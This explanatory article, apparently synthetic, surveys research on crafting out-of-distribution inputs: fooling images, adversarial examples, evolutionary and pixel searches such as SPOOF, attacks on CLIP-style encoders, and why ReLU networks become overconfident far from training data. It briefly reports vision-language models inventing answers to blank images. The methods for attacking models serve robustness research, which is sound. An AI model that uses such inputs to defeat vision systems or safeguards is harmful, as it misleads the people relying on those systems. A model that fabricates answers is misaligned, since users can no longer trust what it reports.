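# Crafting out-of-distribution inputs to find unknown vulnerabilities in deep neural networks

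## Out-of-distribution inputs and the argument for crafting them

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input to a neural network is one that the source of the network's training data could not produce, or would produce only very rarely. Television static is OOD for a network trained to name the animals in photographs, but the network still outputs the name of an animal, often with high confidence. Since at least 2014, researchers have deliberately built OOD inputs, mostly images for image classifiers, to expose failures that ordinary test sets miss. Many of them argue that knowing about these failures leads to more reliable networks.

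### How a classifier turns an image into a label

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and outputs one label from a fixed list. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels is 3,072 numbers, three for each pixel. A deep neural network passes these numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the arithmetic's constants, called parameters, so that the network labels as many training pictures correctly as possible. Much of the research uses a few public data sets: MNIST, with 60,000 handwritten digits for training; CIFAR-10, with small photographs in ten classes; and ImageNet, whose most widely used version has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

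The last layer produces one score per class, which can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then dividing each result by their total. Suppose a classifier with the classes cat, dog and horse gives a picture the scores 2, 1 and 0. The powers are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier outputs "cat" with a confidence of 0.67, where confidence means the largest class probability.

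Subtracting ten from every score gives −8, −9 and −10. Softmax still returns 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, because it depends only on the differences between scores, even though such low scores could be read as strong evidence against all three animals. The probabilities for cat, dog and horse always add up to one, whatever the picture shows, and the network has no output for "none of these". An even split of one third each comes closest, but a blurred photograph that could be any of the three animals deserves the same split. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) distinguish label uncertainty (which class an input belongs to) from OOD uncertainty (whether it comes from the training source at all). They point out that a network trained only to tell cats from dogs may confidently misclassify an airplane if the airplane happens to have some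 feature that separates the two animals.

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) attributed much of the problem to the "closed nature" of softmax and proposed a replacement, OpenMax, which estimates how far an input lies from the training data and assigns some of the probability to an unknown class. A cruder fix is to add a class for "anything else" and train it on examples. Li and colleagues tried this with a network that had to tell keyboards from porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as the examples of everything else. The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble the cups, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the original two classes.

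### What counts as out of distribution

*Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (Yoon, Choi and colleagues, 2022) gives the strict definition, under which an image is OOD if the training source cannot produce it. Formally, p_in(x) is the probability density with which the source produces an image x. The support of the source is the set of all images for which p_in(x) is greater than zero, and an image is OOD if it lies outside this set.

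This definition is exact, but what counts as OOD depends heavily on how one describes the source. Camera sensors add random noise, which is usually modeled as Gaussian (a bell curve), with no limit on its size. Under that model every possible image, even pure static, has positive density, so nothing is OOD. If the source is instead just the list of training pictures, every new photograph is OOD. The support of "photographs of animals" lies somewhere between these extremes, and nobody can write it down.

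Very low density, whether or not it is zero, is the wrong test for OOD images, even though it correctly counts static as OOD. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (Zhang and Wischik, 2022) shows why with elementary probability. Suppose one source produces numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a second source has the same mean but a tiny standard deviation. The second source produces only numbers near 0, where the first source's density is highest. Under the first source's density, these numbers have an average log density of about −0.92, higher than the −1.42 average for the first source's own numbers.

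Similarly, a density model fitted to CIFAR-10 gives higher densities to SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, than to CIFAR-10's own test pictures. The researchers who found this attributed it to SVHN having roughly the same mean as CIFAR-10 and less variation. High dimension makes the problem worse, because the point of highest density can be far from nearly all samples. If the coordinates of each point are 3,072 independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the density is highest at the centre, yet the points land in a thin shell about 55 units away and practically none come within 50. Zhang and Wischik borrow the image of a soap bubble to describe this. Li and colleagues add that density depends on the coordinates, so storing the same pictures on a different brightness scale can change which of them count as low-density.

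Zhang and Wischik instead divide p_out(x), the density under a specified out-of-distribution source, by p_in(x). By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other score misses fewer inputs from that source at the same false-alarm rate. However, this method requires p_out, and there may be no fixed source to define it when a search generates new inputs as it runs.

The definition that holds up best calls an input OOD if the training source never, or almost never, produces inputs of that kind. This depends on the total probability of a region rather than the density at a single point, so the centre of the soap bubble is OOD even though it has the highest density. Somebody still has to choose the kinds, and four cases show how much the classification depends on that choice.

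A car shown to an animal classifier is OOD if the source is photographs that people selected because they show an animal. But many of those photographs also have a car in the background, so it is less clear whether a photograph of a dog beside a car is OOD. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) notes that perfect detection is impossible in general when the supports of the two sources overlap. The same car would be in-distribution for a vehicle classifier. Ahmed and Courville (2020) argue in *Detecting Semantic Anomalies* that the OOD inputs of practical interest are those that differ in meaning, relative to a stated context.

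A sketch of a dog shows a familiar subject in an unfamiliar style. If the source distribution consists of photographs, the sketch is OOD under the definition by kinds, but not under the support test with Gaussian noise, which counts every image as in-distribution. Either way, the sketch has a correct label, which the network should ideally give. Specialists call it a covariate shift when the appearance changes but the label stays the same, and a semantic shift when the input belongs to none of the network's classes.

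The density test goes most wrong on photographs with slight noise. Suppose the source is one fixed picture of a dog plus independent Gaussian noise on each of its 3,072 numbers. Doubling the size of the noise lowers the log density by about 4,600 on average, an enormous drop, but if the original noise was faint, a person still sees the same dog. The support test classifies the noisier image as in-distribution, which is more sensible here.

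The two tests give the opposite results for television static. The support test with Gaussian noise classifies static as in-distribution, while a good density model classifies it as out-of-distribution. A blank grey screen is harder for a density model to exclude, because simple images tend to get high densities. The definition by kinds excludes both, since a collection of animal photographs contains neither.

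"OOD" covers several different things, and results about one may not carry over to another. Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, warn that people may mistake progress in limited cases for progress on OOD data in general. They distinguish transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. Crafted inputs fit most naturally in the last category.

### Crafted inputs, fooling images and adversarial examples

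Most tests use collected OOD inputs, such as when a researcher takes a network trained on CIFAR-10 and shows it the house numbers of SVHN. A crafted input is one that somebody builds or searches for to make a network fail. The case for crafting starts from the gaps in any collection. In an example from Yoon and colleagues, somebody tests a traffic-sign classifier with photographs of cats, which cover only some combinations of fur and eye colour. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) argues more generally that a data set can only show how a network handles features the data set contains.

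A fooling image is a crafted image that a person cannot recognise as any class but that a network classifies with high confidence. The term comes from *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014), whose examples include static that a network labelled a motorcycle with over 99% confidence. An adversarial example is a recognisable input that somebody has changed slightly so that the network misclassifies it. Formally, it is an image x′ = x + δ, where the size of δ is at most some small ε and the network labels x′ differently from x. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) made a network output a label of their choice in 97% of attempts by altering about 4% of the input's features on average, and people still classified the altered images correctly.

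An adversarial example has a correct label that the network misses, whereas a fooling image has no correct label, so the network's failure is its confidence. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, connects the two by reversing the constraint, so that the change must be larger than some amount and the label must stay the same. A photograph can then become coloured noise while the network's output stays the same.

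Whether adversarial examples count as OOD depends partly on convention. *Out-of-Distribution Data* (Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2024) classes them as the covariate shifts nearest to the training data. It also identifies a combined case, in which someone slightly perturbs an image that is already OOD so that it gets past a safeguard.

### Tools for searching and measuring

Gradient ascent is the most direct way to craft an input. The gradient gives how much the probability of a chosen class would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. The searcher adjusts all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises this probability, recomputes the gradient, and repeats, with no constraint to keep the picture recognisable.

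An adversarial example has to stay near the original image, within a perturbation ball. This ball is the set of all inputs in which every pixel differs from the original by at most a fixed amount. If that amount is 8 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, a pixel that starts at 100 may end anywhere between 92 and 108. Projected gradient descent repeatedly takes a gradient step towards a wrong answer, then moves any pixel that has left its range back to the nearest permitted value. The search is often run from several random starting points.

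Both methods need white-box access, meaning the searcher has the network's parameters and can compute gradients. With black-box access, the searcher can only submit inputs and read the outputs. *Resilience and Security of Deep Neural Networks Against Intentional and Unintentional Perturbations* (Sayyed, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the searcher can then estimate the gradient from many queries, make random changes and keep those that help, or attack a substitute network and hope the same input also works on the target.

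Some searches use a generative model, a network that turns a short list of numbers into an image resembling its own training data. Yoon and colleagues, for example, search over lists of 64 numbers. Every candidate is a more or less plausible picture, whereas a search over raw pixels tends to produce noise.

An OOD detector scores each input and uses a threshold on that score to reject inputs from outside the training distribution. The simplest score is the classifier's confidence, with low confidence taken as a sign of an OOD input. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) proposed this score as a baseline, but also calls the softmax probability a misleading proxy for confidence when viewed in isolation. These positions are compatible because a network can be far too confident on all inputs and still be slightly less confident on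 OOD ones. Other detectors measure how far the network's internal features for an input lie from those of the training images.

Researchers usually summarise a detector's performance by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a random OOD input a higher OOD score than a random in-distribution input. If two OOD inputs score 0.9 and 0.4 and two in-distribution inputs score 0.5 and 0.1, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. The AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

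A second measure, the false positive rate at 95% true positives, is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) reported a fall in this rate from 34.7% to 4.3% in its main comparison. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks with ImageNet as the training distribution and found an average rate above 60% for detectors that rely on the classifier's output scores. The gap between these figures shows that results depend heavily on the choice of networks and test data. Both measures also describe performance only on the OOD inputs the tester chose, whereas a crafted input is designed to be a bad case.

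### What "reliable" can mean

In its simplest sense, reliability is accuracy on normal inputs, meaning the share of in-distribution test images that a network labels correctly. A network with very high accuracy on these images can still classify an image of static as a motorcycle.

Another sense is that confidence matches accuracy, which statisticians call calibration. Of all the answers given with a confidence of 0.8, four in five should be right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. On a batch of fooling images with confidence 0.99, the gap is 0.99, since none of the answers can be right. But the measure needs a correct label for each image, and the choice of labels can hide a problem. In Borji's experiments, photographs that have become noise keep their original labels. The network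 outputs those labels with confidence near 1, so the calibration error is near zero.

The third sense is refusing to answer when no answer is right. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) have this sense in mind in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* when they write that giving an OOD input an ordinary class label significantly compromises a model's reliability. Refusal in this sense differs from OOD detection. According to *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), evaluations of OOD detection depend on the task and the training data and don't consider the network being monitored. A perfect OOD detector would therefore reject a sketch of a dog that the network labels correctly and accept an ordinary photograph that the network mislabels.

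### The argument in four premises

The case for crafting OOD inputs is scattered over several papers, none of which states it whole. Reconstructed, it runs:

1. Existence: networks fail confidently on OOD inputs.
2. Discovery: searching for such inputs turns up kinds of failure that nobody had listed.
3. Relevance: these failures bear on the real use of networks.
4. Repair: knowing them permits repairs that extend beyond the particular inputs found.

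Therefore, crafting OOD inputs improves reliability.

Nguyen and colleagues provided early support for the premise that such vulnerabilities exist, and *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) found the same failure in newer architectures. The claim that crafted inputs can uncover unknown vulnerabilities is stronger, because it requires finding a new kind of failure rather than another fooling image. Yoon and colleagues say that their searches revealed weaknesses in OOD detectors that earlier tests had overlooked. People often justify tools for interpreting networks by the hope of understanding OOD behaviour, but Casper and colleagues report comparatively few cases in which such tools identified a previously unknown bug.

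To show why fooling images matter, Nguyen and colleagues imagined an intruder getting past a face-recognition camera with a patch of noise that no bystander would find suspicious. A sceptic can reply that most cameras never receive such an image, and that it isn't a valid input because a person who knows the task couldn't confidently give it one of the task's labels. The premise that these failures matter holds only if there is either an attacker with a motive or some link between failures on crafted inputs and failures on ordinary ones.

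The argument depends mostly on the repair premise. Without it, crafting would yield only a list of faults and perhaps some caution about where to use the network. *Revealing the Distributional Vulnerability of Discriminators by Implicit Generators* (2021), a typical example, generates OOD samples that a network labels with high confidence and then trains the network to give them nearly equal class probabilities. If this training changes the network's output only on those samples and similar ones, the gain is small, because an unlimited number of other OOD inputs remain. A weaker form of the argument could hold without the discovery premise, since crafted examples of a familiar failure would still be useful training data.

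## Fooling images and the searches that find them

The existence premise is that networks fail confidently on OOD inputs. In 2014 Nguyen and colleagues tested versions of LeNet and AlexNet, which both did well on ordinary images. The LeNet version, a small network, mislabelled only 0.94% of MNIST's test digits. The AlexNet version picked the right one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes for 57.4% of test photographs, close to the best result at the time. The researchers produced unrecognisable images by accident, having hoped that a search for high-confidence images would find recognisable ones.

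### The 2014 searches

Two of the three searches in "Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled" used an evolutionary algorithm, which alters candidates at random and keeps the best ones. The algorithm, MAP-Elites, searches for all the classes at once and keeps an archive of the highest-confidence image found so far for each class. In every round, the program picks an image from the archive at random, alters it, and runs the network on the result. The new image replaces the stored image for any class in which it gets higher confidence. The best "starfish" image can therefore become the best "baseball" image after a few alterations. The search uses only the network's outputs, so black-box access is enough.

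How an alteration affects the image depends on how the program stores it. Direct encoding stores each pixel value separately. The images start as random noise, and each value's chance of changing per alteration starts at 10% and halves every 1,000 generations. Because the values change independently, the results look like static.

The alternative is a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour. The program stores and alters only this small network. Every pixel comes from the same formula, so the pictures have regular structure. Passing the horizontal position through a bell curve gives left-right symmetry, and passing the vertical position through a sine wave makes the pattern repeat from top to bottom. CPPNs can also draw recognisable things. On the website Picbreeder, people choose the CPPN pictures they like best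 as parents of the next generation. The ImageNet network's first label for the resulting pictures was often related to the name the breeder had chosen.

On MNIST, every run with direct encoding took fewer than 50 generations to produce, for each of the ten digits, an image of static that LeNet labelled as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence. By generation 200, the median confidence was 99.99% with either encoding.

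Because MNIST is small, Nguyen and colleagues suspected that LeNet had overfitted, meaning that it had learned peculiarities of its training digits. They therefore repeated the searches on AlexNet, which was trained on about twenty times as many pictures. Direct encoding did much worse than on LeNet. After 20,000 generations, AlexNet's median confidence in the directly encoded images was 21.59% across the 1,000 classes, although 45 classes reached 99%. CPPNs reached a median of 88.11% in 5,000 generations.

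AlexNet was typically less confident about real photographs than about the CPPN images. *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* reports a median confidence of 60.3% over all 50,000 validation photographs, and 86.7% over those that AlexNet labelled correctly. Rejecting every answer below 88% confidence would therefore discard more than half of the correct answers on photographs and still accept about half of the CPPN images.

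The CPPN searches did worst on dogs and cats, which take up more than a hundred of ImageNet's classes. Nguyen and colleagues offered two explanations. AlexNet was trained on more pictures of dogs and cats than of most things, so it may have overfitted less on them. Or the classes may be too similar. If an image raises the scores of ten dog breeds equally, softmax can't give any of them more than 10%, even if their combined probability is close to 100%. If the second explanation is right, the low confidence isn't evidence that the network is harder to fool on these classes, because it still misclassifies the image but divides its confidence among several labels.

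The third search was gradient ascent. It started from the mean ImageNet image plus faint noise and followed the gradient until AlexNet's confidence in the chosen class reached 99.99%. The resulting images were mostly unrecognisable. Penalising large pixel values and blurring the image slightly after each step brought out some recognisable features but lowered confidence somewhat. With heavier blurring, many classes never reached 99%.

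Some of the evolved baseballs, matchsticks and sunglasses look like the real thing once one knows the label, so they are not fooling images in the strict sense. The researchers relied on their own judgement of what people would recognise. The static images are more clearly unrecognisable, but they were less successful at fooling the network on ImageNet.

### Transfer and the three-network ensemble

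Nguyen and colleagues tested whether fooling images exploit quirks of one network or something any network would learn from the same training data. They evolved CPPN images on one network and showed them to another. Two ImageNet networks that differed only in their random starting parameters gave the same top label to 64.4% of the images on average, but they agreed with at least 99% confidence on only 6.1%. The corresponding figures for two MNIST networks were 46.0% and 27.3%.

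Transfer between different designs was weaker. AlexNet agreed with GoogLeNet, a deeper network, on the labels of 20.7% of the images evolved on GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet agreed with AlexNet on 17.3% of those evolved on AlexNet. If the second network had picked labels at random, agreement would have been about 0.1%. So the images have some features that affect several networks and many that are specific to the network they evolved on.

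Fooling images transfer only partially between networks, so averaging several networks might defend against them. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by evolving images to raise the average confidence of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. After 4,000 generations, 231 of the 1,000 classes had an image with an average confidence of at least 90%. These images fooled all three networks, since an average that high requires at least 70% confidence from each.

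The median over all classes was 65.2%, which could come from fooling only the two similar networks, AlexNet and CaffeNet. An image that completely fooled both but had no effect on GoogLeNet would average 66.7%. The ensemble made the search harder, but it was a weak test of how much diversity would help because it had only three networks, two of which were nearly identical.

### The 2025 re-run and SPOOF

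AlexNet is long obsolete, and the 2014 results did not show whether better networks have the same fault. In 2025, Gupta and colleagues re-ran both evolutionary searches on AlexNet and two later networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. Like AlexNet, ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture, but it has many more layers. ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, cuts the picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and computes how each patch relates to all the others.

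They also added a much simpler search of their own, SPOOF, which does without a population of images:

1. Start with a black image and a target class.
2. Pick one pixel and one of its three colour channels at random, and give it a random brightness.
3. Run the network on the changed image.
4. Keep the change if the probability of the target class has risen. Otherwise undo it.
5. Repeat until the search has used 50,000 tries.

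The program undoes every change that doesn't help, so the confidence never falls. The table gives the median confidence over ImageNet's 1,000 classes for each search. Each try is one run of the network, and tries are counted per class.

| Search | Tries per class | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPPN, 2014 settings | 2,000 | 90.81% | 51.62% | 79.48% |
| CPPN, extended | 50,000 | 99.15% | 81.82% | 92.41% |
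| Direct encoding, 2014 settings | 8,000 | 25.89% | 28.67% | 95.08% |
| Direct encoding, extended | 50,000 | 99.91% | 79.51% | 99.49% |
| SPOOF | 50,000 | 96.85% | 98.02% | 99.61% |

With the original settings, the re-run on AlexNet came close to the original median confidences of 88.11% for CPPNs and 21.59% for direct encoding. But with about six times as many tries, the median for direct encoding rose from 25.89% to 99.91%, slightly above the CPPNs' median. The poor result for static in 2014 therefore came from the search, and AlexNet was just as easy to fool with noise as with patterns. Low confidence after 8,000 tries doesn't show that a network is robust, because high-confidence images may still exist, as they did on AlexNet for nearly every class.

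SPOOF reached its medians while changing only 2.35% of the black canvas's pixels for AlexNet, 1.25% for ResNet-50 and 3.62% for ViT-B/16. A run over all 1,000 AlexNet classes took about 12 minutes, compared with almost 74 hours for the extended CPPN search.

The medians somewhat overstate how well the search worked. Mean confidence was 75.42% on AlexNet and 79.53% on ResNet-50, so 50,000 tries failed to produce a high-confidence image for a sizeable minority of classes. On ViT-B/16 the mean was 99.41%, and the search failed for hardly any classes.

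By this measure the transformer, ViT-B/16, was the easiest of the three networks to fool. SPOOF brought its median confidence to 95% after 13,700 tries, and even the short search with direct encoding, which had failed on both convolutional networks, reached 95.08%. These results don't establish that the transformer design is the cause, because the three networks also differ in size and training, and only one of them is a transformer. The ranking also changes with the search. CPPN patterns fooled AlexNet more easily than ViT-B/16. ResNet-50 was the hardest to fool with the extended versions of both older searches, but SPOOF reached a higher median confidence on it than on AlexNet.

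SPOOF's success also depended on the starting canvas. It still worked from a white canvas, with a modest delay, but worked worst from random noise. From that start, ResNet-50 was the most resistant model and ViT-B/16 the least.

Three quite different searches found confident failures in image classifiers from three generations of design, which establishes that such failures exist. The network most accurate on photographs was no less vulnerable than the others. Both groups also tried to repair networks by retraining them on the fooling images, with mixed success.

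### How few pixels are enough

*Are DNNs fooled by extremely unrecognizable images?* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2020) was a forerunner of SPOOF. Kumano and colleagues argued that evolved fooling images often keep a trace of the real object, such as the red stitching of a baseball, so the network may just be responding to that trace. They looked for images without one and arrived at sparse fooling images, which are a single colour apart from a few altered pixels.

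They searched mainly with differential evolution, which makes new candidates by adding a fraction of the difference between two existing ones to a third. Their main target was VGG16, a convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. VGG16 gave an all-black image 0% confidence for "plane". After five of the 1,024 pixels were changed, the average confidence was 99%, both for "plane" and for the other nine classes.

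A linear classifier shows how changing a few pixels can produce high confidence. Suppose it has two classes and no constant term, so that the difference between the two scores is a weighted sum of the pixel values. In a black image every pixel is 0, so the difference is 0 and the confidence is 50%. A confidence of 90% requires a difference of ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. White pixels have a value of 255, so five of them with a weight of only 0.002 each contribute 5 × 255 × 0.002 = 2.55, which gives a confidence of about 93%. Kumano and colleagues prove a general version of this condition for linear classifiers and similar ones for two simple nonlinear models. In all three cases, altering more pixels makes the condition easier to satisfy. The proofs don't cover deep networks, where the evidence is experimental.

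Their results include a second case where a search failed although a suitable image existed. On a blue canvas, differential evolution could not get VGG16 to output "car", even with 125 altered pixels. A white-box method succeeded by starting from car photographs and looking for mostly blue images that produced similar values in the network's later layers. On ImageNet, five pixels were almost never enough for ResNet-50, but a longer search found a grey image with ten altered pixels that the network labelled a centipede with 91% confidence.

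Kumano and colleagues put much of the blame on max pooling, an operation in many convolutional networks that keeps the strongest response in each small area and discards its exact position. Scattered dots could then trigger the right responses in an impossible arrangement, which later layers could not detect. They compared four small networks on MNIST and a similar set of clothing pictures, and the one with max pooling was the easiest to fool.

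Max pooling may help such images fool a network, but it can't be the whole cause. The same network without max pooling still reached 100% confidence on black canvases for every digit, though most grey and white ones didn't fool it. A third design, CapsNet, never went above about 22% confidence on the dots, but its confidence on real test images was only 20%. ViT-B/16 contains no max pooling, yet it was the easiest network for SPOOF to fool.

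### Training a network to produce the images

The searches so far improve images one alteration or gradient step at a time. Network inversion instead trains a second network, a generator, which can produce any number of images for each class. In *Network Inversion for Generating Confidently Classified Counterfeits*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) used such a generator to make images that a classifier labels with near-certainty even though they look nothing like its training data.

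The classifier's parameters stay fixed while the generator is trained. The generator takes random numbers and a target and outputs an image. A loss measures how far the classifier's probabilities for that image are from the target, and training uses the gradients of this loss to adjust the generator. Computing these gradients requires white-box access to the classifier.

*Network Inversion of Convolutional Neural Nets* (2024) used a random set of probabilities as the generator's target. A target of 0.5 for one class, with the other 0.5 spread over the rest, favours that class but only at 50% confidence. A later version of the method sets the target to 1 for one class and 0 for all others. The two main terms of the loss, cross-entropy and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, then both equal minus the natural logarithm of the classifier's confidence in the target class, which is 0.69 at 50% confidence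 and 0.01 at 99%. The generator can lower these terms only by producing images that the classifier assigns to that class with more confidence. Further terms penalise images whose internal features are too similar, since the generator might otherwise produce the same successful image repeatedly.

Suhail and Sethi tried this on small convolutional classifiers for MNIST, FashionMNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, and showed counterfeits classified with near-perfect confidence for all ten classes of each dataset. They report neither a success rate over a large batch nor a measure of how far the counterfeits lie from the training data. The paper therefore mainly contributes a new way to generate inputs, and adds less to the evidence that networks fail on them. Once trained, the generator is fast, which is useful for producing a steady supply of new failures.

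The images that inversion produces evidently depend on how the classifier was trained, as well as on the generator. Suhail, Afroz and Sethi (2025), in *TIE*, inverted a classifier after every round of training and put the images with the most uncertain labels into an extra reject class. Over the rounds, the inverted images changed from noise into recognisable prototypes of the classes.

### Models that connect images and text

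Many vision systems now use an encoder rather than a classifier with a fixed list of labels. An encoder turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. OpenCLIP, an open version of the model CLIP, has one encoder for images and one for text, trained so that a photograph and its caption get similar embeddings. The similarity of two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and about 0 if they are unrelated. A search engine can then rank images by their similarity to a phrase.

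In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) looked for a single image that CLIP would match to many captions. Each step of the search improved the image's similarity to whichever caption it currently matched worst. One image made this way for 25 ImageNet classes outscored 99.92% of the real validation photographs of those classes. A classifier can't fail in quite this way, because it can give only one class most of the total probability, while CLIP can give many captions high similarity scores for the same image.

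Freiberger and colleagues trace the weakness to a known gap between the regions where these models place image and text embeddings. Because of this gap, even a well-matched photograph and caption reach a similarity of only about 0.3, which leaves ample room for an unnatural image to score higher. Two later models, BLIP and SigLIP, were also vulnerable.

*SPOOK* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, October 2026) applied the same group's SPOOF method to encoders. The search started from a white canvas, changed random colour values, and kept each change that raised the similarity to a target such as "a photo of an Irish water spaniel". After 50,000 tries, OpenCLIP ranked the intended caption first among 1,000 ImageNet captions for 94.1% of the images. The search had changed roughly 440 of the 150,528 colour values (0.29%). The average similarity was 0.33, compared with 0.27 for real photographs of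 the same classes. Images with an equal number of random dots did no better than chance, so the particular dots mattered.

Mild JPEG compression or a small crop stopped most of these images from fooling the model, and an OpenCLIP model with a different patch size ranked the target first for only 1.1% of them.

The same search worked on DINOv3, an encoder trained on images alone, which shows that the fault doesn't come from joining images to text. The targets were averages of the embeddings of real photographs. The success rate fell from 96.5% for the smallest DINOv3 model to 85.8% for the middle one and 72.5% for the largest. Larger models may be safer, or they may only take more tries to fool, as AlexNet did with static.

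None of these searches targeted a chat-style vision-language model, which takes a picture and a question and answers in sentences. In the nearest test, *To See or To Please* (Hong and Quan, 2026) replaced the pictures in ordinary question sets with blank ones and put the questions to nine open-weight models. In 47.8% of 9,000 cases, the model robustly refused to answer. In 28.1%, it made up an answer even though measurements of its internal processing and outputs showed that it had registered the blank picture and been affected by it. The Qwen3-VL models refused in 93–98% of cases, while Pixtral-12B committed to an answer in 72%.

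A blank picture is OOD for most of these questions, so some chat models clearly fail on OOD inputs. But nobody had optimised these blanks. A plain black image also got 0% for "plane" before Kumano and colleagues changed five pixels, so a 98% refusal rate on plain blanks is weak evidence that a model would withstand 50,000 rounds of adjustment.

### What the images say about learned features

Many of the 2014 CPPN images repeat part of the target object. The "remote control" is a grid of buttons, and the "baseball" has red stitches on white. CPPNs tend to produce repetition anyway, so Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies by hand to test whether the repetition affected the networks' confidence. In many images, confidence fell slightly. They concluded that networks tend to learn small and medium-sized features rather than the overall structure of objects. A network that had learned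 what a whole remote control looks like should become less confident as more buttons are added.

This is a reasonable reading of those images, but the test doesn't fully support it. The drops were small and came from images with conspicuous repetition. More importantly, a search for the highest confidence shows what is sufficient for a label, which can differ from what the network relies on in photographs. In photographs, a remote control's buttons nearly always appear together with its shape. A network could use both the buttons and the shape and still label buttons alone with near-certainty, because nothing in its training penalised that.

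Static and scattered dots are harder to explain this way because they have no visible parts. SPOOF got higher medians than the CPPN search on ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, even though its images had no stitches or buttons. The dots may contain features of the class that people can't see. Kumano and colleagues lean toward this explanation. They compared the second-to-last layer of VGG16 for photographs and for sparse images, and found that the two lay close together within each class. However, their comparison reduced the layer's many values to two dimensions, and points that coincide in a two-dimensional plot can be far apart in the dimensions left out.

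The dots in the nearly blank SPOOK images are not faint versions of the target's real features. Gupta and colleagues blended these images step by step into photographs of the same target. If both had contained the same features, the similarity should have stayed high throughout, but it often dropped sharply in the middle and recovered only as the photograph began to dominate the blend.

How well fooling images transfer between networks is another clue to why they work. A pattern that several networks respond to probably comes from the training data, while one that works on a single network probably comes from that network's parameters. CPPN patterns kept their label on a network of a different design in roughly a fifth of cases, and SPOOK images almost never transferred. For Kumano's sparse images, transfer depended on the direction. Of those that fooled ResNet-50 with at least 90% confidence,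 45% also fooled VGG16 at that level, but only 9% transferred the other way. These numbers are only roughly comparable because the studies used different data sets and criteria for success, but they suggest that the term "fooling image" covers both exaggerated versions of real features and inputs that exploit the peculiarities of a single network.

Nguyen and colleagues' leading hypothesis is that fooling images get high confidence because they lie far from the boundaries between classes. Training a classifier only draws these boundaries, so the region assigned to a class can extend far beyond any photograph of it. An image deep inside that region would get high confidence whatever it shows, even without hidden features.

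## Why networks are confident far from their training data

Nguyen and colleagues hypothesized that networks have large class regions in which they are confident. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved part of this for one large family of networks by showing that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings the network's confidence arbitrarily close to 1.

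### The ReLU theorem

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. ReLU networks alternate this operation with weighted sums. The theorem also applies to networks with convolutions, residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) and average or max pooling, so it covers many convolutional classifiers, including ResNet-50.

For any input, each unit is either on, passing its value along, or off. Once this on/off pattern is fixed, only weighted sums remain, and these combine into a single weighted sum. All inputs with the same pattern therefore form a region in which the class scores are f(x) = Vx + a, where V has one row of weights per class and a has one offset per class. A network with N units has at most 2^N patterns, so the number of regions is finite. Each region is also convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of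 its points stays inside it.

The theorem assumes that no region gives two classes identical rows in V. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that breaks this condition. Then for almost every input x and every ε > 0, there is a factor α for which the network's confidence on αx is at least 1 − ε. The proof has four steps:

1. The points αx form a ray from the origin through x. The ray can't leave a convex region and later return to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one and stay there.
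2. In that last region, the score of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k is the class's row in V. The first term grows in proportion to α, while the offset stays the same.
3. One class has the largest value of v_k · x. Ties occur only on a set of inputs with zero volume, which is why the theorem covers "almost every" input.
4. The lead of this class over each of the others grows without limit. Softmax depends only on these leads, so the class's probability tends to 1.

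Suppose the ray is already in its last region, the offsets are zero, and three classes have scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1.

| Factor α | Scores | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 6, 5, 1 | 0.73 |
| 50 | 30, 25, 5 | 0.993 |
| 100 | 60, 50, 10 | 0.99995 |

The network goes from near indecision to near certainty, although only the input's scale has changed. A common correction for overconfidence, dividing all the scores by a constant called the temperature, only delays this. With a temperature of 10, the example reaches a confidence of 0.99995 at a scaling factor of 1,000 instead of 100. Rejecting low-confidence answers doesn't help either, because these inputs get the highest confidence.

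### A classifier that becomes unsure

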